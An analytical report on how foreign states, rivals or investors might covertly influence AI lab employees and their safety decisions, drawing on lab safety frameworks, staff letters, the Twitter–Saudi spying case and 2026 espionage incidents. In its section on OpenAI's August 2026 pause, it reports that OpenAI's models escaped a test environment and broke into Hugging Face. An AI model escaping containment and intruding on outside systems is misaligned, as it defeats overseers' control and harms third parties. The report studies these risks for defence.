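# Influence Operations Against AI Lab Staff and Their Safety Decisions

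## What counts as an influence operation, and which lab decisions staff can move

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before training, using or releasing a new model, a lab has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It then makes a safety decision, which may be to go ahead, wait, limit who gets access, or spend more on safeguards first. Executives make the final decision, but employees run the tests, write up the results, argue about what the results mean, and sometimes sign a protest or resign over the outcome.

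Anyone with a stake in that outcome therefore has a reason to try to influence the employees, and many people do so openly. An influence operation is a planned effort to change what people believe or decide while concealing its sponsor, purpose or methods. The sponsor could be a foreign state, a competing company or perhaps an investor. There is little public evidence of such operations inside AI labs, far less than of spying and theft, so much of the subject rests on reasoning about how labs make decisions and on analogy with other fields.

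### Telling an operation from an argument

Three questions sort most cases:

- Is the sponsor hidden?
- Is the purpose hidden?
- Does the method rely on deception or coercion?

A single yes is usually enough, as long as the effort aims to change a belief or a decision.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a plain example of an influence operation. It describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably Chinese in origin, that the company had banned. One cluster produced social media comments and images blaming data-centre construction for higher household electricity prices. The other attacked US tariffs and had links to a network of apparently fake accounts spreading a false story that ChatGPT users' data was no longer secure. The operators hid their identities and motives. They targeted the public, not lab staff, and OpenAI found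 no meaningful spread beyond their own activity. The attribution is OpenAI's own, and because the company needs data centres, it has some interest in showing that complaints about them come from abroad.

Many Americans do worry about their electricity bills. An influence operation can use the same sentence as a person with an honest complaint, so neither the truth of a message nor its popularity shows whether it is part of an operation.

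*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) does not count as an influence operation, because readers can see who is asking and for what. In this July 2026 statement, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The request fits into one sentence, and the public list of signatories gives their names and employers. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* names the nonprofits that supported the request, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Readers may still find the request naive, or suspect that a managed slowdown would suit companies already in front.

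Lobbying also belongs on this side, as long as the client is visible. Shortly before the pacing statement, an open letter appeared in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic did not sign it and published its own position three days later (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's commercial interest in the question was plain. A company that secretly paid an institute to make its case would be using a front organisation, which looks independent but takes its money or direction from a hidden sponsor.

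People who sign the same statement can disagree about what they want from it without any sponsor being involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside the pacing statement that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

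Espionage is harder to distinguish from an influence operation because a spy also deceives people and hides a sponsor, but a spy's goal is to get information. Someone who takes a job under a false name to copy model weights (a model's trained parameters) is engaged in espionage. If the same person argues for a weaker safeguard in a review meeting on someone else's instructions, they are also acting as an agent of influence, someone who promotes a sponsor's aims while appearing independent. A lab that catches them stealing weights may never learn that they also tried to influence its safety decisions.

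Open coercion is hard to classify with the three questions. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Most people would call that coercive, but it falls outside the definition because the sponsor, the demand and the penalty were all public, and employees elsewhere could organise against it. A private threat to one researcher meets the definition because the colleagues who weigh that researcher's advice do not know about the threat.

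The questions are about whoever organised the effort, so they are hard to answer from inside a meeting. None of them is about who benefits. A rival state may well gain when an American lab delays a model, and the engineer who asked for the delay may have no connection with that state. But the engineer's sincerity is weak evidence that there is no influence operation, since some agents of influence do not know whom they serve.

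### From test results to a release

The published safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic show where employees' opinions enter a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026, when explaining how its practices fit new laws, the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but in August it announced a revision. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026.

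Before releasing a model, OpenAI first runs automated tests on it. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Staff compile the scores into a Capabilities Report and add any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. Even at this early stage, staff have to judge which observations to include.

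The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", slower work such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. Scores inform this decision but don't determine it; the framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Staff also prepare a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, what would help prevent it and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, requests more testing of the safeguards, or proposes stricter conditions.

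The group only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. They may decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Employees outside this chain may ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, and can report a suspected breach of the framework.

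Events in August 2026 show how much can depend on expert judgement. Based on test results "in addition to expert assessments", OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in a model under development called Astra. Competent people differ on how much doubt to tolerate before saying "cannot rule out". Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

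The new rules also leave a small safety decision to on-call staff. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Anthropic organises its process around a Risk Report, due every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it produces a separate analysis. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. The company then asks other staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to criticise the draft, with staff asked to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the draft and the criticism together. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to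 proceed with development and release.

Afterwards the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback. They must approve the report themselves in one situation, when a major part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models impose much of the same risk anyway. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, also highlights this requirement. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review, according to Anthropic's (2026) change log.

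Anthropic shows its staff more of the paperwork than OpenAI promises to in its framework. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a version with few redactions. Employees who think the company has broken its policy can report it anonymously and choose who receives the report, and the board hears about such reports every quarter. Anthropic also lists a channel for emergencies and another for general suggestions.

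Neither company gives its staff a vote. Staff influence decisions earlier, when they design a test or word a finding, and by raising objections that executives then have to answer. The procedures also give influence to the few people who write the documents the chief executive works from, so someone trying to steer a decision covertly could target them instead of the chief executive. This is an inference from the procedures, and no known operation confirms it.

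Under both frameworks, a lab's safety decisions also depend on what it believes about its rivals. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and announce the change, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. False information about a competitor could therefore change a decision even if every test result were accurate. It might also be easier to plant than a false test result, because fewer people at the lab can check it.

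### What staff have already moved

Employees have openly changed AI companies' decisions before. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew its Maven contract when it expired the following year.

The OpenAI letter of November 2023 worked faster. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Altman's return was agreed within a week, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board. Many of the signers stood to make money from a pending share sale, which outsiders could see and discuss at the time. The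 episode matters here because the staff showed that they could defeat the board, which is the last body that can reverse a release under OpenAI's current framework.

AI staff signed two more letters in 2026. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, TechRadar reported. The second letter, the pacing statement, had 1,134 signatures on its release on July 28, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Nolan counted more than 1,200 a day later, and Willison reported 1,324 in early August.

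The pacing statement has the most companies behind it but is probably the weakest evidence of leverage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies officially endorsed it, so nobody had to pressure management into supporting it. The signers also did not ask any lab to slow down at the time. OpenAI's pause became public three weeks later, but the company attributed it to the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra findings and did not mention the statement.

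Of the two successful protests, the one over Maven was about a contract and the 2023 letter was about who would run the company. Neither was about whether a particular model was safe to release. If staff can reverse decisions of that size, they can probably also affect a release date by making the same threat to leave. But this is an inference, and it is hard to check because release decisions are mostly made in private.

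All four were open acts. They matter for covert influence because such letters have changed companies' decisions before, which gives a sponsor a reason to secretly start or stop one.

### Who might want what

It is tempting to assume that a hostile outsider would always push a lab towards recklessness. The interests do not line up that way.

| Possible sponsor | What it might want | Push | Decisions it would touch |
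|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | The lab slowed while its own companies catch up | More caution | Training pauses, release dates |
| Rival state | Weaker safeguards, so that its operators can misuse or steal the model | Less caution | Access limits, security spending |
| Rival state | Staff divided against each other or against management | Either | Any decision that needs frank internal review |
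| Competing lab | A strong product delayed | More caution | Release date, extra rounds of testing |
| Competing lab | The safety team broken up or gone | Less caution | Quality of testing, later trust in the lab |
| Investor | Earlier revenue | Less caution | Threshold findings, length of testing |

These entries are inferred from what each party would gain, and none is based on a known case at a frontier lab. Investors often urge boards to move faster, and this would count as an influence operation only if it involved concealment, such as an adviser with an undisclosed stake.

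Pushes towards caution are the difficult cases. Experts told Nolan that no single company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk ceding ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the same problem in its title. A competitor would therefore gain much more from caution at one lab than from rules that bind everybody, including itself. But whether a demand applies to one lab or to all of them is a poor test of whether it is honest, because plenty of employees sincerely believe that their own lab should stop, whatever the others do. A management that treated this belief as a sign of foreign influence would lose its most useful critics, and doing so would be convenient for a company that did not want to stop.

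A change that a rival would welcome can also have a domestic explanation, since companies reorganise all the time. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If outsiders cannot agree on whether a safety team still exists, they will not be able to tell from the organisation chart whether somebody wanted it removed.

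### What the public record contains

Spying on AI companies is a documented concern. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November 2026. The cases included a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian charged with stalking employees of Palantir, a data-analysis company. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff for internal risks.

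Anthropic's stock-market filing comes closest to the subject. The company wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", but a false identity is as useful to a thief, or to somebody who just wants the salary, as to an agent of influence. The company also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. That describes a possible future risk, and companies include such warnings in filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

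OpenAI, at least, has also documented operations aimed at public opinion about AI. But Constantin's reporting, OpenAI's report on the Chinese accounts, and the two labs' frameworks do not describe any covert operation that changed a frontier lab's safety decision, so any claim that this has happened is a guess on this evidence.

It is less clear how much comfort to take from that. A successful operation would produce a decision that looked like any other, supported by reasons that honest people also gave. Labs publish their conclusions and some of their reasoning, but rarely the internal debate that came first. On the other hand, these companies leak constantly, their quarrels reach the newspapers within days, and prosecutions, filings and press reports have exposed attempts at spying. A large operation with many recruits and a lot of money would have had trouble staying hidden there, but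 a single trusted adviser with an undisclosed sponsor might not have.

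## Recruiting and pressuring individual employees

An outside intelligence service that wants a trusted adviser inside a lab can try to win over someone who works there. Human intelligence, which means gaining information or cooperation through people rather than technical intrusion, tends to follow a familiar pattern. A recruiter, consultant, academic or official contacts the target for a reason that fits the target's job. The two meet again, exchange small favours, and become friends or business partners. The important request comes later, once the employee owes something or has something to hide.

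Nobody has published a case of this whole sequence at a frontier lab. In the best-documented case of a state recruiting technology company staff, at Twitter in 2014 and 2015, the state wanted user data.

### How Saudi Arabia recruited staff at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo was Twitter's media partnerships manager for the Middle East and North Africa from 2013 to 2015. People in that job were Twitter's contacts for public figures who wanted a verified account or had a complaint, so Saudi officials had a good reason to talk to him.

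The Volokh Conspiracy (2024), a legal blog, quoted the court's account of how the contact grew. People around Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, asked for help with verification. An employee of the prince's foundation, MiSK, then wrote to Abouammo about an "arrangement" between him and Bader Binasaker, a close associate of the prince, and reported an account impersonating the prince. Until then Abouammo was doing his job, since Twitter expected him to deal with such complaints. In December 2014 he met Binasaker at a Twitter meeting in London. Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell online for $42,000, and the two discussed a widely followed account that criticised the royal family.

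Abouammo later gave the Saudis confidential information about dissidents who used Twitter. Prosecutors said the information concerned two dissidents and that he received the watch and two wire transfers of $100,000 each, the Star-Telegram reported. *SCOTUS* (2026), a case summary for federal defence lawyers, gives the figure for the transfers as $300,000. Abouammo left the company in 2015, moved to Seattle and started a social media business.

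A second employee, the engineer Ali Alzabarah, allegedly did far more, accessing more than 6,000 accounts, according to The Verge's *Two former Twitter employees charged with spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019). US prosecutors charged both men and a Saudi national, Ahmed Almutairi, in 2019, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*. Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, soon after Twitter managers confronted him, and has never stood trial.

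In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an agent of a foreign government, conspiracy, wire fraud, two counts of money laundering, and falsifying a record, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The jury acquitted him on five other wire fraud counts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

A federal appeals court upheld Ahmad Abouammo's convictions in *United States of America v. Ahmad Abouammo* (Judges Bress and Lee, 2024). The court ordered a new sentencing hearing because the trial judge had used an outdated method to calculate the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). Abouammo left prison in June 2025 while his appeal continued.

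In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for him on the charge of falsifying a record, an invoice he had made up at home in Seattle. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026) explains that the government should have tried that charge in Seattle, not in California. The ruling did not affect the finding that he had worked for a foreign government.

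The Saudis got what they wanted from a liaison manager and an engineer, neither of them an executive, because both could look up user records. The nearest equivalent at a lab might be someone on a testing or policy team who talks to officials, contractors or outside reviewers as part of the job. The first requests to that person would also be routine, and it would be hard to say when the relationship changed.

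The case is weaker evidence about influence on decisions. Some of the early favours involved small company decisions, such as which accounts to verify. But the trial was about private information leaving Twitter, and nobody showed that the Saudis had changed any of the company's policies.

### Money, conviction, fear and affection

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines the main ways to recruit or pressure an employee. The report, published in July 2026 by RAND, a US research organisation, covers the theft of techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Its definitions also apply to influence operations, because they describe how a sponsor gains an employee's cooperation, whatever the sponsor then does with it.

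The RAND researchers use the category "bribes and cooperation" for cases in which an adversary pays or persuades someone to act on its behalf. The act may be just a favour, and the person may already want to take revenge on an employer or serve a cause. Their example of a financial motive is Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow.

Payment can also go through intermediaries. In 2025 the Justice Department accused two people of helping China's Ministry of State Security arrange a "dead drop" payment (cash left at an agreed spot) and look for recruits in the US military. So the person who approaches an employee does not have to be an intelligence officer, or even a foreigner.

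Cash may work less well at frontier labs than it did at Twitter, since many frontier lab researchers are already rich from company shares. A sponsor might have more success offering a senior post, funding for a project the lab has turned down, or the promise of being taken seriously.

Ideological appeal probably matters more in AI than in most industries, because lab employees hold strong views about whether racing to develop AI is reckless, whether models should be open, and which country should lead. A recruiter who finds an employee with a useful view only has to encourage it. The recruiter can also pretend to represent a cause the employee supports, making the employee an unwitting agent of influence. Some of the atomic spies of the 1940s acted from conviction, and they took much greater risks than an employee would by speaking up in a meeting.

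Grievance and belief often occur together. A safety researcher whose warnings management has ignored may be angry with the company and also convinced that it is doing harm. A sponsor who wanted a delay could offer that researcher sympathy, legal help or an audience. An honest journalist or campaign group could offer the same things, and most researchers in this position have no hidden sponsor.

Extortion threatens the target, or sometimes the target's family, with physical, legal, financial or other harm instead of offering a benefit. Adversaries often create the leverage themselves. They persuade someone to do a small improper thing by presenting it as trivial, then reveal that it was serious, perhaps criminal, and threaten to report it unless the person keeps cooperating. This is why small favours matter so much in recruitment. An engineer who has shown a friendly consultant one internal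 chart may later fear dismissal more than the consultant's next request. The threat is much weaker if the lab lets staff admit a first mistake without losing their jobs.

Seduction works more slowly. Foreign intelligence services have sought long romantic or sexual relationships to gain information and lasting access to the people who hold it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the field's small size and frequent conferences make targets easier to find. Seduction also suits influence operations because people talk about work at home and often take a partner's opinion seriously. An employee could sincerely adopt a new view this way without being aware of having done anything wrong.

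Elicitation means drawing information out of someone in conversation without revealing the purpose. It needs no lasting relationship and can happen at a dinner, after a talk or in an online forum. AI researchers are exposed to it because their culture rewards open discussion and because they may not know which details their employer considers secret. Elicitation doesn't change a decision by itself, but a sponsor could use it to learn which members of a review group are undecided, what evidence would persuade them, and who has fallen out with whom. Researchers can also pick up information in casual conversation that affects a decision. A researcher who hears from a friend at a rival lab that its next model is nearly ready may repeat this in a meeting about whether to delay.

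The RAND report lists former employees as a separate category because they take knowledge with them when they leave. They also still have friends at the lab. Staff may take an opinion more seriously from a respected ex-colleague than from a stranger, and few would ask whether someone had paid for it.

### How feasible the experts think it is

Participants in the RAND study rated human intelligence threats "highly feasible" for attackers at all five levels of capability, which correspond to RAND's five security levels. The weakest attacker is roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The strongest is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the resources of a state. Workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence as the most important category of threat, ahead of hacking.

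RAND consulted 20 experts. Ten came to a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed in their own time. They received worksheets beforehand and rated, on two-point scales, whether each method of attack was feasible and whether a lab could counter it. The researchers combined these answers into scores from one to five, then compared the attack and defence scores to find where protection looked too weak or too strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

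Because each answer had only two possible values, a high score mainly shows that the experts agreed. It does not measure how often such attacks happen or succeed. The panel was small and leaned towards security, with three participants who had expertise in human intelligence attacks, one in AI research and one in AI safety.

The finding is also easier to believe for some methods than for others. An amateur with $1,000 can start a conversation at a conference or call a former employee, but would struggle to keep up a false romance for a year. The researchers cite former employees and social engineering, which means tricking staff into helping an attack, as examples of methods open even to the weakest attackers. They attribute the success of these methods mainly to human and procedural failures by the defender.

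A larger difficulty is that the experts were rating theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cover the loss of confidential information, and other security aims only where they overlap with it. Influence is harder than theft. An employee can give away a technique in one careless remark, but to change a safety decision they usually have to persuade colleagues, or hold a position where nobody checks their judgement, and they may have to keep up the effort for months.

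On the other hand, an employee would more readily agree to argue for a delay they half believe in than to copy a file. The ratings support the claim that outsiders can reach lab employees and win some of them over, but nobody has measured how often that would change a decision.

### When the employee takes nothing

Spies often get caught because they have to move information or money, which can leave records. Alzabarah allegedly accessed thousands of Twitter accounts, and Abouammo received money from Saudi Arabia through banks. Security teams can look for employees who download unusual files, visit rooms they don't need to enter or run searches unrelated to their work.

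An employee could influence safety decisions for a sponsor while acting within their job. Someone who helps to write OpenAI's Capabilities Report could leave out a worrying observation or describe it as noise. A member of an advisory group could argue or vote for lighter safeguards. If the sponsor wanted a delay, either could ask for another round of tests. A colleague who disagrees will probably attribute these choices to caution, optimism or bad judgement. Omissions are the hardest to notice, because only someone who has seen the raw results can tell that anything is missing.

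One of RAND's examples of recruitment through ideology shows how hard it is to determine afterwards what effect a recruited employee had on an organization's work. Ana Montes spied for Cuba while she was a leading Cuba analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Besides passing on secrets, she helped write assessments that American officials used, including one in 1998 that concluded Cuba posed little military threat. After her arrest in 2001, officials disagreed about whether she had slanted it. Other analysts had worked on the assessment, and many people with no link to the Cuban government agreed with its conclusion. Montes pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit espionage, which did not require anyone to determine what her analysis had changed.

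Any evidence in an influence case is likely to concern the relationship between the employee and the person influencing them. Investigators might find an undisclosed payment, a trip someone else paid for, or instructions that came shortly before the employee changed their mind. A change of mind alone proves very little, so listing people who have changed their minds would be a bad way to look for agents.

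The employee may also have broken no law. In the United States, it is legal to hold a mistaken view, give an employer poor advice, or repeat a friend's argument at work. But concealed payment or direction makes a legal difference. Devin's Digest (2024), a legal blog, lists two of Abouammo's convictions that would be relevant here. He was convicted of acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government, which requires agreeing to act under that government's direction or control, and of honest services fraud, which covers schemes that use bribes or kickbacks to deprive an employer of a worker's loyal service.

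Neither offence requires the theft of a document. In principle, prosecutors could use the first against an employee who knowingly argued for a weaker safeguard on a foreign government's instructions, and the second against one who took a rival company's bribe to do the same. This is an inference from the offences, and no prosecutor is known to have tried such a case over a safety decision. The law would do little against an employee who received no money and did not know that a friend's advice came from a sponsor.

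### The cases of 2026

The closest recent parallel to the early stages of recruitment is a set of emails that the security firm Proofpoint described in October. According to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026), a group the firm calls TA419 sent them under the names of real people. In February it posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at a US think tank for feedback on the military use of Claude, the company's AI model. From July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House technology official, and as a former State Department economist. The emails invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls.

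The hackers first sent flattering requests of a kind that policy experts receive all the time. Later, they sent infected files or tried to obtain passwords. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee*, says they wanted access to the researchers' cloud accounts.

Proofpoint linked the group to China through its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied US accusations of hacking. The group approached fewer than ten people. Proofpoint concluded that it was more interested in how the United States makes AI policy than in technology. The case is relevant to influence operations because a sponsor has to understand a decision before trying to change it. But the targets worked at think tanks, universities and law firms, and Anthropic was involved only because the group impersonated one of its employees. Nobody has reported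 that the group tried to change the targets' opinions.

On September 30, a security team sweeping a conference room at OpenAI's office in San Francisco found a hidden recorder plugged into the back of a television. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reported that, according to the FBI, executives often used the room to discuss confidential matters, including strategic decisions, priorities and dealings with government. OpenAI added a camera, which allegedly filmed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television on October 5. The FBI arrested him four days later.

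Prosecutors charged Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. They did not say in the complaint why he might have wanted the recordings, according to the Associated Press story *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI had seen no sign that he had improperly taken or opened model weights, source code or customer data.

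The suggestion of a foreign sponsor came up in the argument over bail. On October 19, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), citing WIRED's account of the court filing, adds that the royal was allegedly recruiting him for a job on a planned AI project in Saudi Arabia. One message from May said that "Saudi needs you more" than the US, and Alfozan allegedly agreed.

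Appeals to patriotism and offers of a good job are classic inducements, but companies and governments also use them in honest hiring. According to prosecutors, the offer was for him to leave OpenAI, which would be odd if a sponsor wanted to keep him inside the company. The offer is not evidence that anybody asked him to plant a recorder.

On November 24 Tse allowed the release of Alfozan, who has not been convicted of any crime, on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent, according to a CNBC report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not over. The judge cited insufficient evidence that Alfozan had been spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem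 Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the government asked the court on November 25 to revoke the release, with a hearing due on December 3.

If the accusation is true, somebody came close to overhearing how OpenAI's leaders make decisions. A sponsor could have learned from a recording which executives disagreed about a release and what worried them, and that knowledge would be a good start for an influence operation. It would be just as useful to a thief, an investor or a competitor. Nobody has publicly accused Alfozan of trying to change a decision.

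Constantin reported that a Russian was charged with stalking Palantir employees, which may have been a way to pressure them. Frightening an employee can be a step towards extortion, but stalking is an attempt at influence only if the stalker wants a particular decision or favour. The charge alone does not show that the accused made a demand or had a state sponsor. Palantir also does not develop frontier models.

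Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that many labs use for training, resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Less than two weeks later the board reinstated him and said, citing information from the US government, that his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. He apologised at a Senate hearing on December 3 for falling short of company standards, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but that lawmakers indicated they would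 continue their own investigation.

None of this shows that the relationship was a recruitment attempt or that it affected a decision at Nvidia. Still, an untested suspicion left the company without its chief executive for almost two weeks, and its board relied on information from the government to judge the risk of bringing him back. A sponsor who wanted a cautious or inconvenient executive out of a frontier lab might not need to recruit anyone, because a credible rumour that the executive was already working for somebody else could be enough.

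## Placing people and gaining leverage over the organisation

A sponsor can influence a lab without winning over anyone who already works there. It could get its own person hired, tempt an inconvenient researcher to leave, or become an investor, supplier or customer that the company cannot risk upsetting. Hiring and departures change who advises the executives, and a financial relationship changes how much the executives stand to lose by following that advice.

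### False applicants

Candidate placement means preparing someone to get a job at an organisation so that they can serve an outside sponsor. The preparation might involve a forged identity, or it might be coaching, a paid degree or a well-timed introduction for someone using their real name.

In the securities filing that mentions applicants using false identities, Anthropic also said it expected to "continue to be targeted", Constantin reported. Anthropic separately warned about pressure on staff after hiring, which is a different problem because it can affect people who were genuine applicants.

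Anthropic is spending more on the risk. Ma reported in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (2026) that the company hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. The whole company was growing quickly, so these numbers are at best a rough sign of its concern.

The best-documented false applicants are North Korean. Thousands of IT workers apply for remote jobs at foreign companies on the government's behalf, often with stolen American identities, and United Nations experts have estimated that they earn it $250 million to $600 million a year. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced searches of 29 suspected "laptop farms" in 16 states. A laptop farm is a home or office where a local helper keeps company computers running so that an employee in Asia appears to be working in the United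 States. One helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, helped workers get jobs at more than 300 companies and was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison.

These applicants can get past ordinary checks. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains other firms' staff to recognise security threats, hired a software engineer after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer was a North Korean using a stolen identity and a photograph altered with AI. KnowBe4 found out when the new laptop started loading malware as soon as it arrived, and the security team cut off the laptop's access the same evening.

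The known motives of these North Korean workers are wages for the regime and access to data or cryptocurrency. Some have also extorted employers by threatening to publish stolen files. In one of the 2025 cases, prosecutors said someone overseas had opened files, including export-controlled data, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. No prosecutor has described a North Korean worker trying to change an employer's decisions.

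A worker with a stolen identity would be a poor choice for influencing safety decisions. Such a worker needs to avoid attention, and usually does remote technical work without attending the meetings where executives discuss a release. Safety researchers at frontier labs also tend to have published papers, former supervisors and friends at other labs, all of which are hard to fake. A sponsor would probably do better with a real researcher who used their own name and hid only their relationship with the sponsor.

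Identity checks would not find that person. A deeper investigation of finances and contacts might, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting only in their two highest security levels. They think labs might need the government's help with some of the measures at those levels.

Placement is slow, too. OpenAI's leadership picks the members of its Safety Advisory Group, so a new employee can't just apply to join. The sponsor would have to wait for its candidate to earn a reputation, and after several years of honest work the candidate might have changed their mind about the sponsor. Someone hired to write or run tests could be useful to the sponsor sooner, and so could an outside expert whom a lab asks to criticise a draft risk report. These are guesses about where a placement would be useful. No placement intended to change a safety decision at a frontier lab has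 been publicly documented.

### Hiring a safety team away

A competitor can weaken a lab's judgement by hiring away its safety staff with better offers, without placing anyone inside the lab. Suppose four people understand a lab's tests for dangerous biological knowledge, including why a threshold is where it is and which strange results turned out to be noise. If three leave in the month before a release, the fourth may still finish the report on time, but fewer people will be able to tell whether it is wrong, and perhaps nobody will have enough standing to insist on a delay.

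Hiring employees away from a rival lab is normally lawful competition. California, where most leading American labs have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. Companies there have got into more trouble for agreeing not to recruit from each other than for recruiting. Google, Apple and four other technology firms settled a Justice Department case over such agreements in 2010, and four of the firms later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. Employees also have good reasons to value the freedom to leave, especially if they think their lab is ignoring a danger.

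Hiring can be unlawful under American antitrust law if a company takes on talented people to deny them to a competitor rather than to use them. A federal appeals court accepted this narrow exception in *Universal Analytics v. MacNeal-Schwendler* (1990), but the company that complained lost because its rival had given the new employees real work. A lab would almost certainly give a good safety researcher real work too.

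Researchers move between the labs. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in May 2024, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini moved there from Google DeepMind in 2025, according to entries in the *‘Anthropic’ directory* on gwern.net. In January 2026 Anthropic hired Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's work on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. A few weeks later OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned that February without joining a competitor and said he hoped to study poetry.

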